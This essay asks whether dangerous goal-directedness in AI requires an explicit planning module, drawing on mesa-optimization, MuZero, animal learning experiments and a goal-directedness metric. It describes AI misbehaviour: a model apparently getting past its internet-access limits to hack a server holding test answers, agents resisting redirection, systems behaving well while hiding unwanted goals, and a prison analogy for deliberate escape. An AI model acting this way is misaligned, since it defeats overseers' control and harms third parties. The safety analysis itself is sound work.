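# Does Dangerous Goal-Directedness Require an Explicit Planning Module?

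## The claim and the argument behind it

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour adapts to bring about a particular outcome. A chess program has a good deal of it, because it adjusts its moves to its opponent's and still tends to win, while a wall clock has none. Many people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) worry about goal-directed systems with a long horizon, meaning that their actions serve an outcome many steps or days ahead. Such a system could keep working towards something its makers never intended, and find a way round their attempts to stop it.

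One common reply is that today's AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, have no explicit planning module, so they cannot pursue long-horizon goals and therefore cannot be dangerous in the way that goal-seeking systems might be. Planning means forming possible courses of action, evaluating them by their predicted consequences, and acting on the result. An explicit planning module is a part of a system that does the planning and that an observer can tell apart from the rest.

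Moving to another city by September is an everyday example of a long-horizon goal. In May the mover starts looking at flats. In July she gives notice on her old one and books a van. In August the van company cancels, so she borrows a friend's van and still moves by September. Her steps in May make sense only because of the move they lead to. It seems obvious that she was planning, but it is much less clear what that involved or whether a particular part of her did it.

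### Some machine-learning terms

A neural network is a large mathematical function that turns input numbers into output numbers through a series of layers. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets these weights. It repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. In reinforcement learning, the network acts in an environment, such as a game, and the algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour tended to earn reward. The result is a policy, a mapping from what the system observes to what it does next. The network may also contain a world model, which is information that can be used to predict the effects of actions.

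A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Each run of the network, called a forward pass, gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An ordinary program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating until the answer is complete. Many current models write out reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act.

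### Four premises

Set out in full, the argument is this:

1. An AI system is dangerous in the relevant sense only if it can pursue goals over long horizons and around obstacles.
2. Such pursuit requires planning.
3. Planning requires a dedicated component.
4. Today's trained networks have no such component.

Hence today's trained networks are not dangerous in this way.

The argument is valid in form. A dangerous system must pursue long-horizon goals, which requires planning, and planning requires a planning component. The system has no such component, so it is not dangerous. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject a premise or show that a word changes meaning between steps. Some critics dispute Premise 1 because a system might do great harm without searching for anything, but the conclusion covers only harm that comes from pursuing goals.

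The meaning of "planning" tends to shift between a strict sense and a loose one. In the strict sense, it means something close to search, which is generating several candidates, scoring each, and returning the best. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026), in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, report that decision tree search, which explores possible actions and what might follow from them, has become the main framework in cognitive science for modelling how people plan. In the loose sense, it covers whatever makes early steps fit a later outcome. Suppose the woman in the example has moved nine times before. She might simply do in May what worked in previous years, without comparing alternatives, and most people would still say she planned her move.

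Premise 2 is easy to accept if "planning" covers what the experienced mover does. Premise 3 is most believable if "planning" means search, because listing options, scoring them and picking one does seem to need a dedicated component. But the argument fails if "planning" has the loose sense in premise 2 and the strict sense in premise 3. The lack of a planning component would then show only that the network does not search. The network might still make early steps fit a later outcome by some other means, which is all that premise 2 requires.

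A defender can repair this by using "planning" in one sense throughout, but one premise then becomes a substantial claim about how minds and machines work, which isn't true by definition. On the strict sense, premise 2 becomes the claim that nothing reaches a distant goal around obstacles without comparing candidate courses of action. On the loose sense, premise 3 becomes the claim that every process that fits early steps to late outcomes is carried out by a separate part of the system. These claims are separate, because pursuing a distant goal might require planning even if planning doesn't require a separate part.

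Premise 4 has a double meaning too. It can mean that engineers designed no planning component into the network, or that training produced none. Anyone who can read the code can check the first. For an ordinary language model it is true: the code specifies layers and how they connect, and contains no routine for comparing plans. The second is a claim about what billions of weights compute once training has set them, and reading the code does not settle it. The argument needs the second, since a component that arose in training would plan as well as one that an engineer wrote. Narrowing premise 3 to designed components does not help, because nobody designed the human brain and people plan. (How distinct a part must be before it counts as a component at all is a matter of degree.)

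### Where the idea of search as the danger comes from

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, an influential paper by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), is about the possibility that training might produce a search procedure nobody asked for. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches possible outputs, policies or plans for those that score high on an objective function (a rule that gives each option a score) that is "explicitly represented within the system".

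On this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on what goes on inside it, not on what it achieves. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very reliably but runs no search. Its designer did the searching. Similarly, training has optimized most image classifiers for low error, but they do no optimizing themselves.

A neural network could, however, run a search itself. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, and they call the training algorithm the base optimizer. The worry is that the two may have different objectives. Suppose that training rewards a network for reaching the door in a maze, and that every door in training happens to be red. The network might learn to search for routes to doors or for routes to red things, and it would score the same in training either way. In a new maze with blue doors and red furniture, a network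 that searches for red things would navigate skilfully to the furniture.

The paper gives little support for the short step from here to the four-premise argument: if the danger comes from mesa-optimizers, and mesa-optimizers search, then a network that does not search looks safe. Hubinger and colleagues warn that "mesa-optimizer" means the whole network, running an optimization process, and not a subsystem or subagent. So even a definition that requires search does not support premise 3. On premise 2, they assume that search gives a system enough structure to have coherent objectives, but concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for this. They do say that the systems of 2019 produced no dangerous mesa-optimizers, but they leave the question open for later systems and add that it would be hard to tell whether a given model was one.

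They also gave a reason to expect learned search, in the form of a toy model. Let *P* be the total optimizing effort that training supplies, in bits, where one bit halves the set of options still in play. Let *N* be the number of different situations in the environment, each needing its own policy. Let *x* be the effort the network itself puts into each situation when it runs, and *f*(*x*) the training effort needed to produce a network that can do so. Training spreads whatever is left over across all *N* situations, while the network can direct its whole effort at the one in front of it. The best amount of search is then

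*x*\* = argmax over *x* of [ (*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x* ]

Learning to search becomes more useful as the environment becomes more varied, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits of training effort to produce a network that contributes 10 bits of search whenever it runs. With 10 situations, the same effort could instead give each situation 100 bits of tuning, so tuning is better. With 1,000 situations, it could give each only one bit, so search is better by nine bits per situation.

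Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model rests on questionable simplifications, and they list pressures in the other direction. Developers often use far more computation to train a network than to run it, which favours a bundle of well-tuned habits. A penalty on slow answers also favours habits. So does a hand-written search routine, like the tree search in the strongest chess and Go programs of the time, because it leaves less for a learned one to do. This last point is a problem for premise 4 because, other things being equal, leaving a designed planner out of a system strengthens the pressure on training to produce one.

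### Newport's argument about language models

The best-known public version of the argument comes from Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University. In *Can an A.I. Make Plans?*, an article for The New Yorker, Newport (2024) first described how the language model GPT-4 could play decent chess, and then some simple tasks that it got wrong. Researchers at Microsoft had given it the equation 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 92 and asked it to change one number on the left so that the total became 106. (Changing the 4 to a 6 does it.) GPT-4 failed at this, at a five-move Towers of Hanoi puzzle, and at writing a poem whose last line reversed the words of its first. In another group's tests of stacking blocks and scheduling shipments, GPT-4 was the best of several models and succeeded 12 per cent of the time.

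Newport argued that these tasks all require the solver to look ahead, and that goal-directed behaviour "almost always requires us to look into the future". This is premise 2, hedged with "almost". He stated premise 4 without a hedge when he said that neither larger models nor different training would fix the problem. In a summary for his blog readers, he wrote that language models "can't perform true planning" because their architecture is static and runs in one direction, with no way to iterate or to explore new possibilities on demand.

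The test results are out of date, since later language models easily handle problems of this size. The architectural point matters more because it was meant to hold for every successor. It is correct about a single forward pass, in which information goes through the layers once. But a reader objected under the blog post that each token goes back in as input for the next pass, so the system as a whole does contain a loop, and a model can write down a plan and then follow it. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, Newport (2026) gives much the same explanation for why models that reason in writing do better, which is that the text lets them store intermediate results and use them later. He adds that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model actually reached its answer. That is a good reason not to take a chain of thought at face value, but it does not support the claim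 that nothing iterates.

Newport thought that combining language models with other programs that do simulate the future could still make AI dangerous, but that people would have to build the combination. In the June 2024 podcast episode *Debunking The AI Reset*, he called the added program "control logic". His main example was Cicero, Meta's system for playing the negotiation game Diplomacy. Its control program simulated possible moves and chose among them, and the language model put the resulting messages into words. Cicero's developers did not want it to lie, so they left lies out of the moves it considered. This reassured Newport, because human programmers who write the planner know what is in it. But he limited the point to systems built "so far", and he expected accidents, such as an agent booking a $20,000 flight because nobody had set a price limit.

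By late 2025 the claim sounded stronger. In *The Case Against Superintelligence*, Newport said of agents built on language models, "There are no intentions. There are no plans." Newport described them as a word guesser and an ordinary program that calls it repeatedly. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* makes a related argument that relies less on simulation. It argues that steering the world takes feedback, memory, actuators and persistent goals, while language models only predict. However, an ordinary program wrapped around a model can supply at least the feedback, memory and actuators, and can repeat the goal in every prompt.

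In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its systems had broken into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test of hacking skills. Newport (2026), in *Did OpenAI's New Model "Go Rogue"?*, wrote that the model "came up with a quirky (but rational) plan" to break into the server that held the solutions to the test. The surrounding program then carried out the plan, first getting past the limits on its internet access and then chaining several security flaws together. In this account, the surrounding program does far less than Cicero's did. Newport (2026), in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, describes such agents as a simple loop. Without simulating or comparing anything, the program sends the model a goal and the current state, prompts it for the next action, "blindly executes" the answer, updates the state and repeats.

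Newport himself describes a system that pursued a goal over a long horizon and around obstacles, although no human had written a planner for it. This is hard to reconcile with the four premises. If the model planned using a component that arose in training, premise 4 is false. If it planned without one, premise 3 is false. If nothing in the system planned at all, because the model was only continuing familiar kinds of text, premise 2 is false.

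Newport still denies malicious intent, which he calls a "nonsensical notion" for models with a static architecture. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, an essay Archer (2026) wrote with Nobel Suhendra, similarly argues that language models are "plot extenders" that continue a story already under way and cannot step back to question a plan or make it their own. Both points may be right, but none of the four premises involves intent or ownership, and a system can still hack a server by following a plan that no part of it owns. Newport seems to accept this. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026), he predicted "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" from long-running agents. His case against catastrophe now rests on his view that language models are limited, and no longer on their lack of a planner.

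## What counts as an explicit planning module

In practice, planning can be more or less explicit, and systems range from programs with a readable search routine to lists of stored responses. The four-premise argument, however, assumes that a system either has a planning module or lacks one.

### From written planners to lookup tables

In the most explicit cases, engineers write the planner. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes one such system, MuZero. Its neural network turns observations into an internal state, predicts the next state and reward for any hypothetical move, and estimates how good a state is and which moves look promising there. An ordinary program uses these predictions to run a tree search. It simulates a move, then a move after that, and so on, and mostly plays the moves it explored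 most often. MuZero runs 800 of these simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games. The world model came from training, but people wrote the search and could delete it without changing the network.

A less explicit kind of planning module is a learned search in an identifiable part of a network. In value iteration networks and TreeQN, which are only partly learned, engineers design some of the layers to carry out a planning calculation, and training fills in the details. If training produced a search without such help, an observer would have to find the part that does it, as researchers have tried to do in networks that play chess or the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

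Planning may also be spread across the whole network. The network still forms and evaluates options, but the weights involved also have many other functions, and no part can be singled out as the planner.

An amortised policy stores the results of earlier search or learning, so it needs little or no search when it acts. MuZero contains such a policy. When Schrittwieser and colleagues cut the search to a single simulation in Atari games, so that the policy alone chose the moves, the system still played well. They suggest that the policy had "learned to internalise the benefits of search". The least explicit system is a lookup table, which lists an action for each situation it covers. Unlike a policy, which will produce some action in a new situation, though perhaps a bad one, a table gives no action for a situation it doesn't list.

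### A delivery robot with two routes

A robot might work on a warehouse floor with three rows and four columns of cells. Shelves fill the two cells in the middle, so the other ten form a loop. The robot starts at the left end of the middle row and takes parcels to a desk in the top right corner. Going over the top takes four moves, and going around the bottom takes six. Every system described above can learn to go over the top, and their behavior looks the same on an ordinary day.

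Now a barrier closes the third cell of the top row. A robot that plans marks this on its map and works backwards from the desk, giving each open cell a distance one greater than that of its nearest neighbour. The top route has gone and the bottom one takes six moves, so it heads down at the first attempt. If the desk moves to the bottom right corner instead, the same calculation gives four moves by the bottom and six by the top. Whether engineers wrote this calculation, or one part of a network or the whole of it learned to do it, makes no difference to the robot's route. (It does need to know about the barrier. With an old map, it would plan a route straight into it.)

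The robot with a lookup table goes up, turns right and keeps pushing against the barrier until somebody rewrites the table. If the desk moves, the robot still takes parcels to the corner where the desk used to be.

A model-free agent, which learns from reward without a world model or planner, copes slightly better. A simple one stores, for each move from each cell, an estimate of how many moves it takes to reach the desk, counting that move. After every move, it replaces that move's estimate with one plus the lowest estimate stored for the cell where it ended up. Just before the barrier, its estimate for moving right is two. Two failed pushes raise this to three and then four, which is also its estimate for turning back. But in the previous cell, the top route still has the lowest estimate, so if the robot turns back, it soon returns to the barrier. It keeps going back and forth until the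 higher estimates have spread to the start.

Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, study both kinds of change in simulated mazes modelled on Edward Tolman's experiments with rats. They stress that planners and model-free learners differ in kind here, not just in speed of learning. A planner that knows about a change can choose correctly without retraining, whereas a model-free learner must generally first travel from the start to the place that changed.

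They also examine a halfway case, the successor representation. For each cell, the robot stores how often it can expect to visit every other cell from there, with later visits counting for less. *Reward Bases* gives the derivation. Let *r* be the list of rewards in each cell, *T* the probabilities of moving between cells, and γ a discount for each step of delay. The values of the cells are then

*V* = *r* + γ*Tr* + γ²*T*²*r* + … = (*I* + γ*T* + γ²*T*² + …)*r* = *Mr*

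The matrix *M* holds the expected visits, and the reward appears only in *r*. Suppose the robot learned *M* by wandering round the loop at random, with γ at 0.9. From the cell above the start, the expected discounted visits are about 0.66 to the top right corner and 0.45 to the bottom right. From the cell below the start, these figures are reversed. If the desk moves to the bottom right corner, the robot multiplies *M* by the new *r* and immediately heads down. But if a barrier closes the top row, *M* still includes journeys through the closed cell, and the robot keeps going up until it has learned a new *M*. So a system can adapt at once to a moved goal but not to a blocked route.

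Passing both tests does not prove that a system plans, either. If the positions of the desk and the barrier varied during training, and the policy receives both as inputs, it may take the right route at the first attempt without any search. *Model-based spatial navigation in the hippocampus-ventral striatum circuit* acknowledges this for moving goals, but adds that learning values for many goals takes much longer. In this tiny warehouse, even a lookup table could choose the right route, using 810 entries, one for each combination of robot position, desk position and at most one barrier.

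A much simpler robot would also reach the desk after either change. It follows the loop upwards, turns round whenever it meets a barrier, and stops when it sees the desk. With the top row closed, it takes ten moves, as does a planner that discovers the barrier only on reaching it. On the next delivery, the planner goes straight down in six moves, while the simpler robot takes ten again.

| System | A barrier closes the top row | The desk moves |
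| --- | --- | --- |
| Planner, whether written, learned in one part or spread out | Adapts once it knows of the barrier | Adapts at once |
| Successor representation, learned by wandering | Needs retraining | Adapts at once |
| Amortised policy for one layout and one desk | Needs retraining | Needs retraining |
| Amortised policy trained on many layouts and desks | May adapt at once | May adapt at once |
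| Lookup table for one layout and one desk | Somebody must rewrite it | Somebody must rewrite it |
| Rule of turning round at barriers | Arrives, with wasted moves | Arrives, with wasted moves |

### Where alignment writers have drawn the line

The robot that turns round at barriers is an example of what Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, calls control. Demski's own example is a heat-seeking missile, which steers by its sensors and can fly only one path. Selection, like search, compares candidates and keeps the best, as in simulated annealing, where a computer tries many solutions to a problem and returns one. The definition of an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues covers only selection. Demski doubts this choice because systems seem to become agent-like before they start to search. A missile might have a simple model of where its target is and calculate its course from a formula,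 without comparing courses. A chess program uses both control and selection, since it plays one real game and chooses its moves by comparing imagined ones.

Demski tries several ways to define the distinction between selection and control precisely, and finds a counterexample to each. One proposal is that selection gets perfect feedback on every option, but chess programs search with only rough scores. Another is that selection depends only on the final result, but natural selection, a clear case of selection, acts on creatures while they are alive. Demski comes to suspect that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system.

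*Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (Wentworth, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of search by where the options are. Suppose you have a pile of rocks and want the heaviest one that does not outweigh a reference weight. You can put the rocks on a balance one by one, which is search in the territory, or weigh them all first and look through a spreadsheet of the results, which is search in the map. The search procedure can be the same in both cases. Making the map takes extra work and adds chances for error, but the map can be used for tasks that nobody had in mind when making it, as the planning robot's map is when the desk moves.

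Several readers doubted that the distinction is sharp. A spreadsheet is a physical object too, and someone looking for an ice cream stand in a park may keep switching between the map on their phone and what they can see. The distinction is also more about world models than planners, because finding a map inside a network would not show that anything searches it.

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge calls a system a direct optimizer if it works out a fresh answer to each situation, as a chess program does when it builds a tree of moves. An amortised optimizer instead applies a learned mapping from situations to good answers. The chess program needs only the rules and a lot of computation, while an amortised player has to see millions of games first. Millidge expects this difference to matter for safety, because a direct optimizer with enough computation can depart arbitrarily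 far from its past behaviour, while an amortised one is limited by how well its training generalises.

Experiments on MuZero suggest that this contrast is too strong for real planners. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) trained it on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a simplified Pac-Man and then tested it on new ones. Search with its learned model helped only very slightly, and performance dropped sharply beyond 125 simulations per move. Replacing the learned model with a perfect simulator helped more, but scores still levelled off far below what training on the new mazes would have achieved. The search relied on an amortised policy and amortised value estimates, which did not generalise well. In a discussion of *Beren’s “Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation”*, a summary of Millidge's post, one reader objected that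 a direct optimizer sounds almost exactly like a mesa-optimizer; if so, the new term does not make mesa-optimizers any easier to detect.

Millidge also argued, much as Newport does for premise 4, that a powerful search is hard to run in a single forward pass, which has a fixed length and doesn't support branching. But Millidge was uncertain about this and noted that a search could form across several forward passes, linked by the text the model generates.

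*Optimisation* (Douglas, 2026) offers a newer version of the idea. It contrasts a hacker, whose actions follow from predictions about what will work, with bacteria that evolve resistance to antibiotics. Douglas calls the bacterial case selective optimization, which is easy to confuse with Demski's "selection", a term that includes tree search. Douglas accepts that many systems mix both kinds of optimization, and readers added that prediction may itself involve selecting among hypotheses.

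The essay *Clarifying mesa optimization* argues that current neural networks probably fall somewhere between explicit search and pure heuristics. Its example is a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who has no time for a proper tree search and relies on heuristics shaped by years of slower searching. The essay argues that networks will similarly use a messy stack of heuristics with bits of search mixed in, because they have a limited number of layers and repeating the same search step in each would waste space. It predicts, for instance, that a language model will use different internal circuits to choose moves in chess and in Go, although one search algorithm could handle both.

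If this is right, premise 4 could be true of every current network without revealing much about what those networks can do. The weakness of the idea is that almost anything can count as a little optimization. The essay says that the attention layers of a language model might technically qualify as search, and that there is probably no clear point at which a network starts to optimize. It also says that its arguments would need rethinking if future networks used more loops.

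Carlsmith makes a different distinction, between a system's goal and the abilities that serve it. In *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness*, a clean system has a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursues whatever is in the slot. The planning robot is clean because changing one entry, the position of the desk, redirects everything it does. A policy trained for a single desk has no such entry. In a messy system, goals, beliefs, habits and skills are tangled together. Carlsmith illustrates this with two applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the wages for animal charities, while Fred simply enjoys the work. They are equally clever and fit, but Fred will probably do the job better because Bob's compassion interferes with his skill.

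Carlsmith admits he is not fully clear on the distinction between clean and messy systems. Even the cleanest system consists of small computations that do not look goal-directed on their own, so whether a system counts as clean may depend on how closely one looks. Carlsmith places humans somewhere in the middle of the range and says that messy systems can seek power, as humans do. A network may therefore pursue goals even if it has no separate place for them.

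### Tests for planning and for a module

Since behaviour alone cannot separate a planner from a well-trained policy, and none of these distinctions is sharp, evidence for planning has to come from inside the system. The definition of planning gives three tests:

1. Before it acts, the system forms at least one possible course of action, such as going round the bottom. (Search requires several.)
2. It evaluates that course by its predicted consequences. If the prediction changes from "arrives" to "hits a barrier", the evaluation should change too.
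3. The evaluation causes the action. If an experimenter alters it inside the system, the system should act differently.

A network can easily pass the first test by accident. If the robot always goes over the top, its current cell determines the rest of its route, so a probe (a small classifier that reads information from a network's activations) might predict the next four cells perfectly from that cell alone. Only an intervention can show that the network uses the information the probe reads to choose the robot's route.

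An experimenter must also be able to remove or alter a module while the rest of the system keeps working. MuZero's tree search meets this condition. Hamrick and colleagues switched it off in trained agents across seven tasks, and the agents scored only about 7 points lower, on a scale where random play scores 0 and full MuZero 100. The loss was small partly because most of the benefit of search had come during training. In a related comparison that included the board game Go, agents that used search throughout training but not afterwards scored 90, while agents trained with only one step of lookahead scored 47. Search at the moment of acting still mattered a great deal in Go and in a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. In the other tasks, the policy that remained without the planner pursued the same goal nearly as well.

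Even if a planning module can be removed from an agent, another may not work in its place. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced the tree search with a breadth-first search, which tries every move in turn, the agent performed much worse than with no search at all. The policy guides the original search towards likely moves, but breadth-first search also has to evaluate other moves, for which the value estimates were poor.

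Lesion studies apply the same test to brains. Russek and colleagues describe experiments in which damage to one part of a rodent's striatum, a region deep in the brain, stopped the animal from adjusting its behaviour when a reward lost its value. Damage to a neighbouring part left that flexibility intact, even after the long training that usually produces rigid habits. This suggests two separable systems, one flexible and one habitual. However, both parts belong to parallel circuits with similar structures and similar links to dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward. Russek and colleagues therefore suggest the two may run much the same kind of computation on different inputs.

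## What counts as dangerous goal-directedness

Premise 1 is that an AI system is dangerous in the relevant sense only if it can pursue goals over long horizons and around obstacles. To test this premise fairly, we need a definition of goal-directedness that refers only to behaviour. If having a goal meant searching for ways to reach it, as it does in the definition of a mesa-optimizer, a system without search would be harmless by definition. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have all proposed behavioural definitions, and whether a thermostat, a digger wasp or a chess program counts as goal-directed depends on which one is used.

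### Treating a system as if it had goals

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) described three ways to predict what something will do. The physical stance relies on the thing's makeup and the laws of physics, as when a cook predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. The design stance relies on what the thing is for, so anyone can say when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. You work out what the agent ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

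In Dennett's view, any system whose behavior this strategy predicts reliably and in detail really does have beliefs and desires. On this strategy's account, a chess computer won't take your knight because it knows it would then lose a rook, and it doesn't want to lose one. A thermostat turns off the boiler because it believes the room is warm enough. Dennett even extended the strategy to lightning, which an electrician once told him always wants to find the best way to ground.

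A standard that counts lightning as goal-directed is low. A goal is worth attributing to a system when it predicts more than a simpler description does, which is a matter of degree. Saying that a thermostat has beliefs adds nothing to the fact that its switch opens at 20 degrees. But an opponent couldn't predict a chess program's next move from a short description of its circuits, whereas assuming that the program wants to win rules out most of its legal moves.

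The digger wasp has long been the standard example of behaviour that only looks purposeful. She leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance to her burrow, inspects the inside, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects again, supposedly for ever. Dennett used this story repeatedly over 30 years. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces it to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who in 1879 described moving one wasp's cricket forty times with the same result. But in another colony of the same species, Fabre found that the wasps skipped the inspection after two or three trials and dragged the cricket straight in. Many wasps in later experiments did the same. Assuming that a wasp will do whatever gets the cricket into the burrow therefore predicts the second colony's behaviour after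 a few trials, but not the first's.

### Rats that no longer want the reward

Psychologists have a stricter criterion, which goes back to an experiment with hungry rats. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained the rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food regardless of what they did. They then made some rats averse to the first food and others averse to the second. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) explain in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* that the lever food was sucrose pellets and that the rats were made ill with an injection of lithium chloride. When the rats could press the lever again, but received no food for it, those averse to the lever food pressed less than the others.

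The rats got no food in the final test, so a nasty taste after pressing could not have taught them to stop. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that the lever gives pellets and that pellets are now bad.

A second test, contingency degradation, changes the link between action and outcome. When the food starts to arrive whether or not the animal presses, the animal presses less, as *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes. On this criterion, an action is goal-directed if it changes both when its outcome loses value and when the outcome no longer depends on it, and a habit if it continues regardless.

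The same lever press can be a habit or a goal-directed action. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reports that in ordinary training about 360 rewarded presses can create a habit, so that rats keep pressing for food they would refuse to eat. But when the lever worked only during a 30-second tone, and food was available in only about half of the tones, rats still pressed less for food that had been devalued, even after roughly 1,054 rewarded presses. When every tone brought food, pressing did become a habit. Bouton explains that animals pay less attention to what they are doing once the reward is predictable.

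An agent can pass the test on one step of a task and fail it on an earlier step. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for a sugar solution. After an injection that made them ill, the rats did less of the second action the next day but just as much of the first. In a second experiment, some rats tasted the solution again before the test, and these did less of the first action too. So even in a two-step sequence, the change in the solution's value did not automatically affect the first step. Tests of an AI system for a long-horizon goal should therefore cover its early steps as well as its last ones.

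A thermostat meets half of this criterion. If someone turns the dial down from 20 degrees to 15, it stops signalling for heat at once, but if someone disconnects the boiler, it keeps signalling all winter. Fabre's stubborn wasps arguably fail in a similar way, since they kept inspecting when inspection no longer led to getting the cricket in, while the wasps in the other colony changed their behaviour. If a programmer reverses the scoring in a chess program that searches, the program will play to lose from its next move, but a network that learned its moves from millions of games and does not search will keep playing to win until someone retrains it.

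One difficulty in applying the criterion to AI is that a rat can find out for itself that pellets make it ill, whereas somebody has to tell an AI system that an outcome has lost its value. For an agent that takes instructions in words, the nearest equivalent is to cancel the task and see whether the agent stops. If it carries on, it may be acting out of habit or pursuing a different goal from the one its operators gave it. Putting an obstacle in its way would help tell these apart, because an agent acting out of habit is less likely to find a way round.

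### A measure in numbers

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a formula called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It compares a prediction of what a system will do if it acts at random with a prediction that assumes it pursues a given goal with some degree of skill. The more accurate the second prediction is compared with the first, the more goal-directed the system is.

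A utility function, *U*, represents the goal by giving each outcome a score. For every average score that a system could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume nothing beyond that level of success. In a single decision, this policy picks option *d* in situation *s* with a probability proportional to exp(β · E[*U* | *d*, *s*]). The number β stands for skill: at zero the choice is random, and as β grows the policy comes closer to always choosing the best option. If *π* is the system's actual policy, *π*_β the model policy and *n* the number of options, then

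MEG(*π*) = max over β of E_*π* [ Σ ( log *π*_β(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

where the sum runs over all the system's decisions.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best model also gives this a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. A random guess gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's score. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum with two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the formula allows negative values of β. The researchers suggest that one could give such behaviour a negative score.

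They also tried the measure on a small grid where an agent has to reach a target without wind blowing it off a cliff. As they made the agent's actions more random, its score fell towards zero. The score of an agent that acted perfectly also fell as they made the target area larger, because success in an easy task is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to succeed. But when the algorithm searched for the utility function that best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest part of the target, as if only that part counted.

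A high MEG score is not a sign of danger, as some rough calculations show. A thermostat that decides once a minute whether to heat, and always decides correctly, scores 0.69 each time and nearly 1,000 in a day. A chess program with 30 legal moves at each of 40 turns can score at most 136 in a game (40 × ln 30). The thermostat's higher score is reasonable if MEG measures evidence, since chance is a poor explanation for 1,440 correct decisions. All forty times, Fabre's wasp inspected the burrow instead of dragging the cricket in. If the goal is to get the cricket into the burrow, she scores about 28, the highest possible, because she chose the failing option every time. With the suggested minus sign, she would score −28.

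The score also depends on which variables evaluators choose to measure. Any deterministic system can get the maximum score if its goal is defined as taking the actions it takes, so measuring a language model against its own text would be pointless. One theorem is more useful because it lets evaluators find evidence of a distant goal without waiting for the system to reach it. If a system can affect next week's state only through tomorrow's, it must be at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's.

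Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. It behaves the same way in all three cases until somebody changes the cheese. They add a second mouse, so that each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and show that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows. These are good reasons to distrust a single score. But safety depends on which outcomes a system would keep bringing about if conditions changed, and experimenters can learn a lot about that by changing them.

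Behaviour can still be misleading evidence of an agent's goals. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that an agent that keeps failing may lack the ability rather than the goal, and that a system with unwanted goals may behave well for as long as that serves them. Everitt and colleagues proposed addressing the first problem by measuring an agent's abilities in separate tests, then checking how fully it uses them to pursue the goal.

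### What makes a goal dangerous

Thermostats, wasps and chess programs are all goal-directed by at least one of these tests, and nobody fears that they will take over. The systems people fear have a long horizon, so each step may look harmless on its own. They persist when blocked, find means that nobody taught them, and may hide what they are doing. A warehouse robot that takes the other aisle when it meets a barrier is persistent, but it has only two routes. It would pose a different kind of problem if it could also email a forged work order to have the barrier removed.

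These features come in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify AI agents, describes a scale by Chiappetta and Mahari, who based it partly on how American courts have treated intent. At level 0, a system only reacts. At level 1, it can restate a goal but is easy to redirect. At level 2, it keeps to a goal within a single context or a short horizon. Chiappetta and Mahari want regulators to use such levels as thresholds for managing risk. Part of their test is whether a system resists redirection, which is useful against an attacker but a serious problem when the owner is trying to redirect it.

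An example from an online debate about mesa-optimizers shows how pursuing a goal differs from an accident. A prison has five layers of security, each of which works 90 per cent of the time. One prisoner isn't trying to escape but would walk out if she found every door open. If the layers fail independently, she would find them all open once in 100,000 times. Another prisoner behaves much as she does for 23 hours a day but spends the remaining hour working out how to escape. The 1-in-100,000 figure doesn't apply to him, because he can bring about, or wait for, a moment when all five layers fail together.

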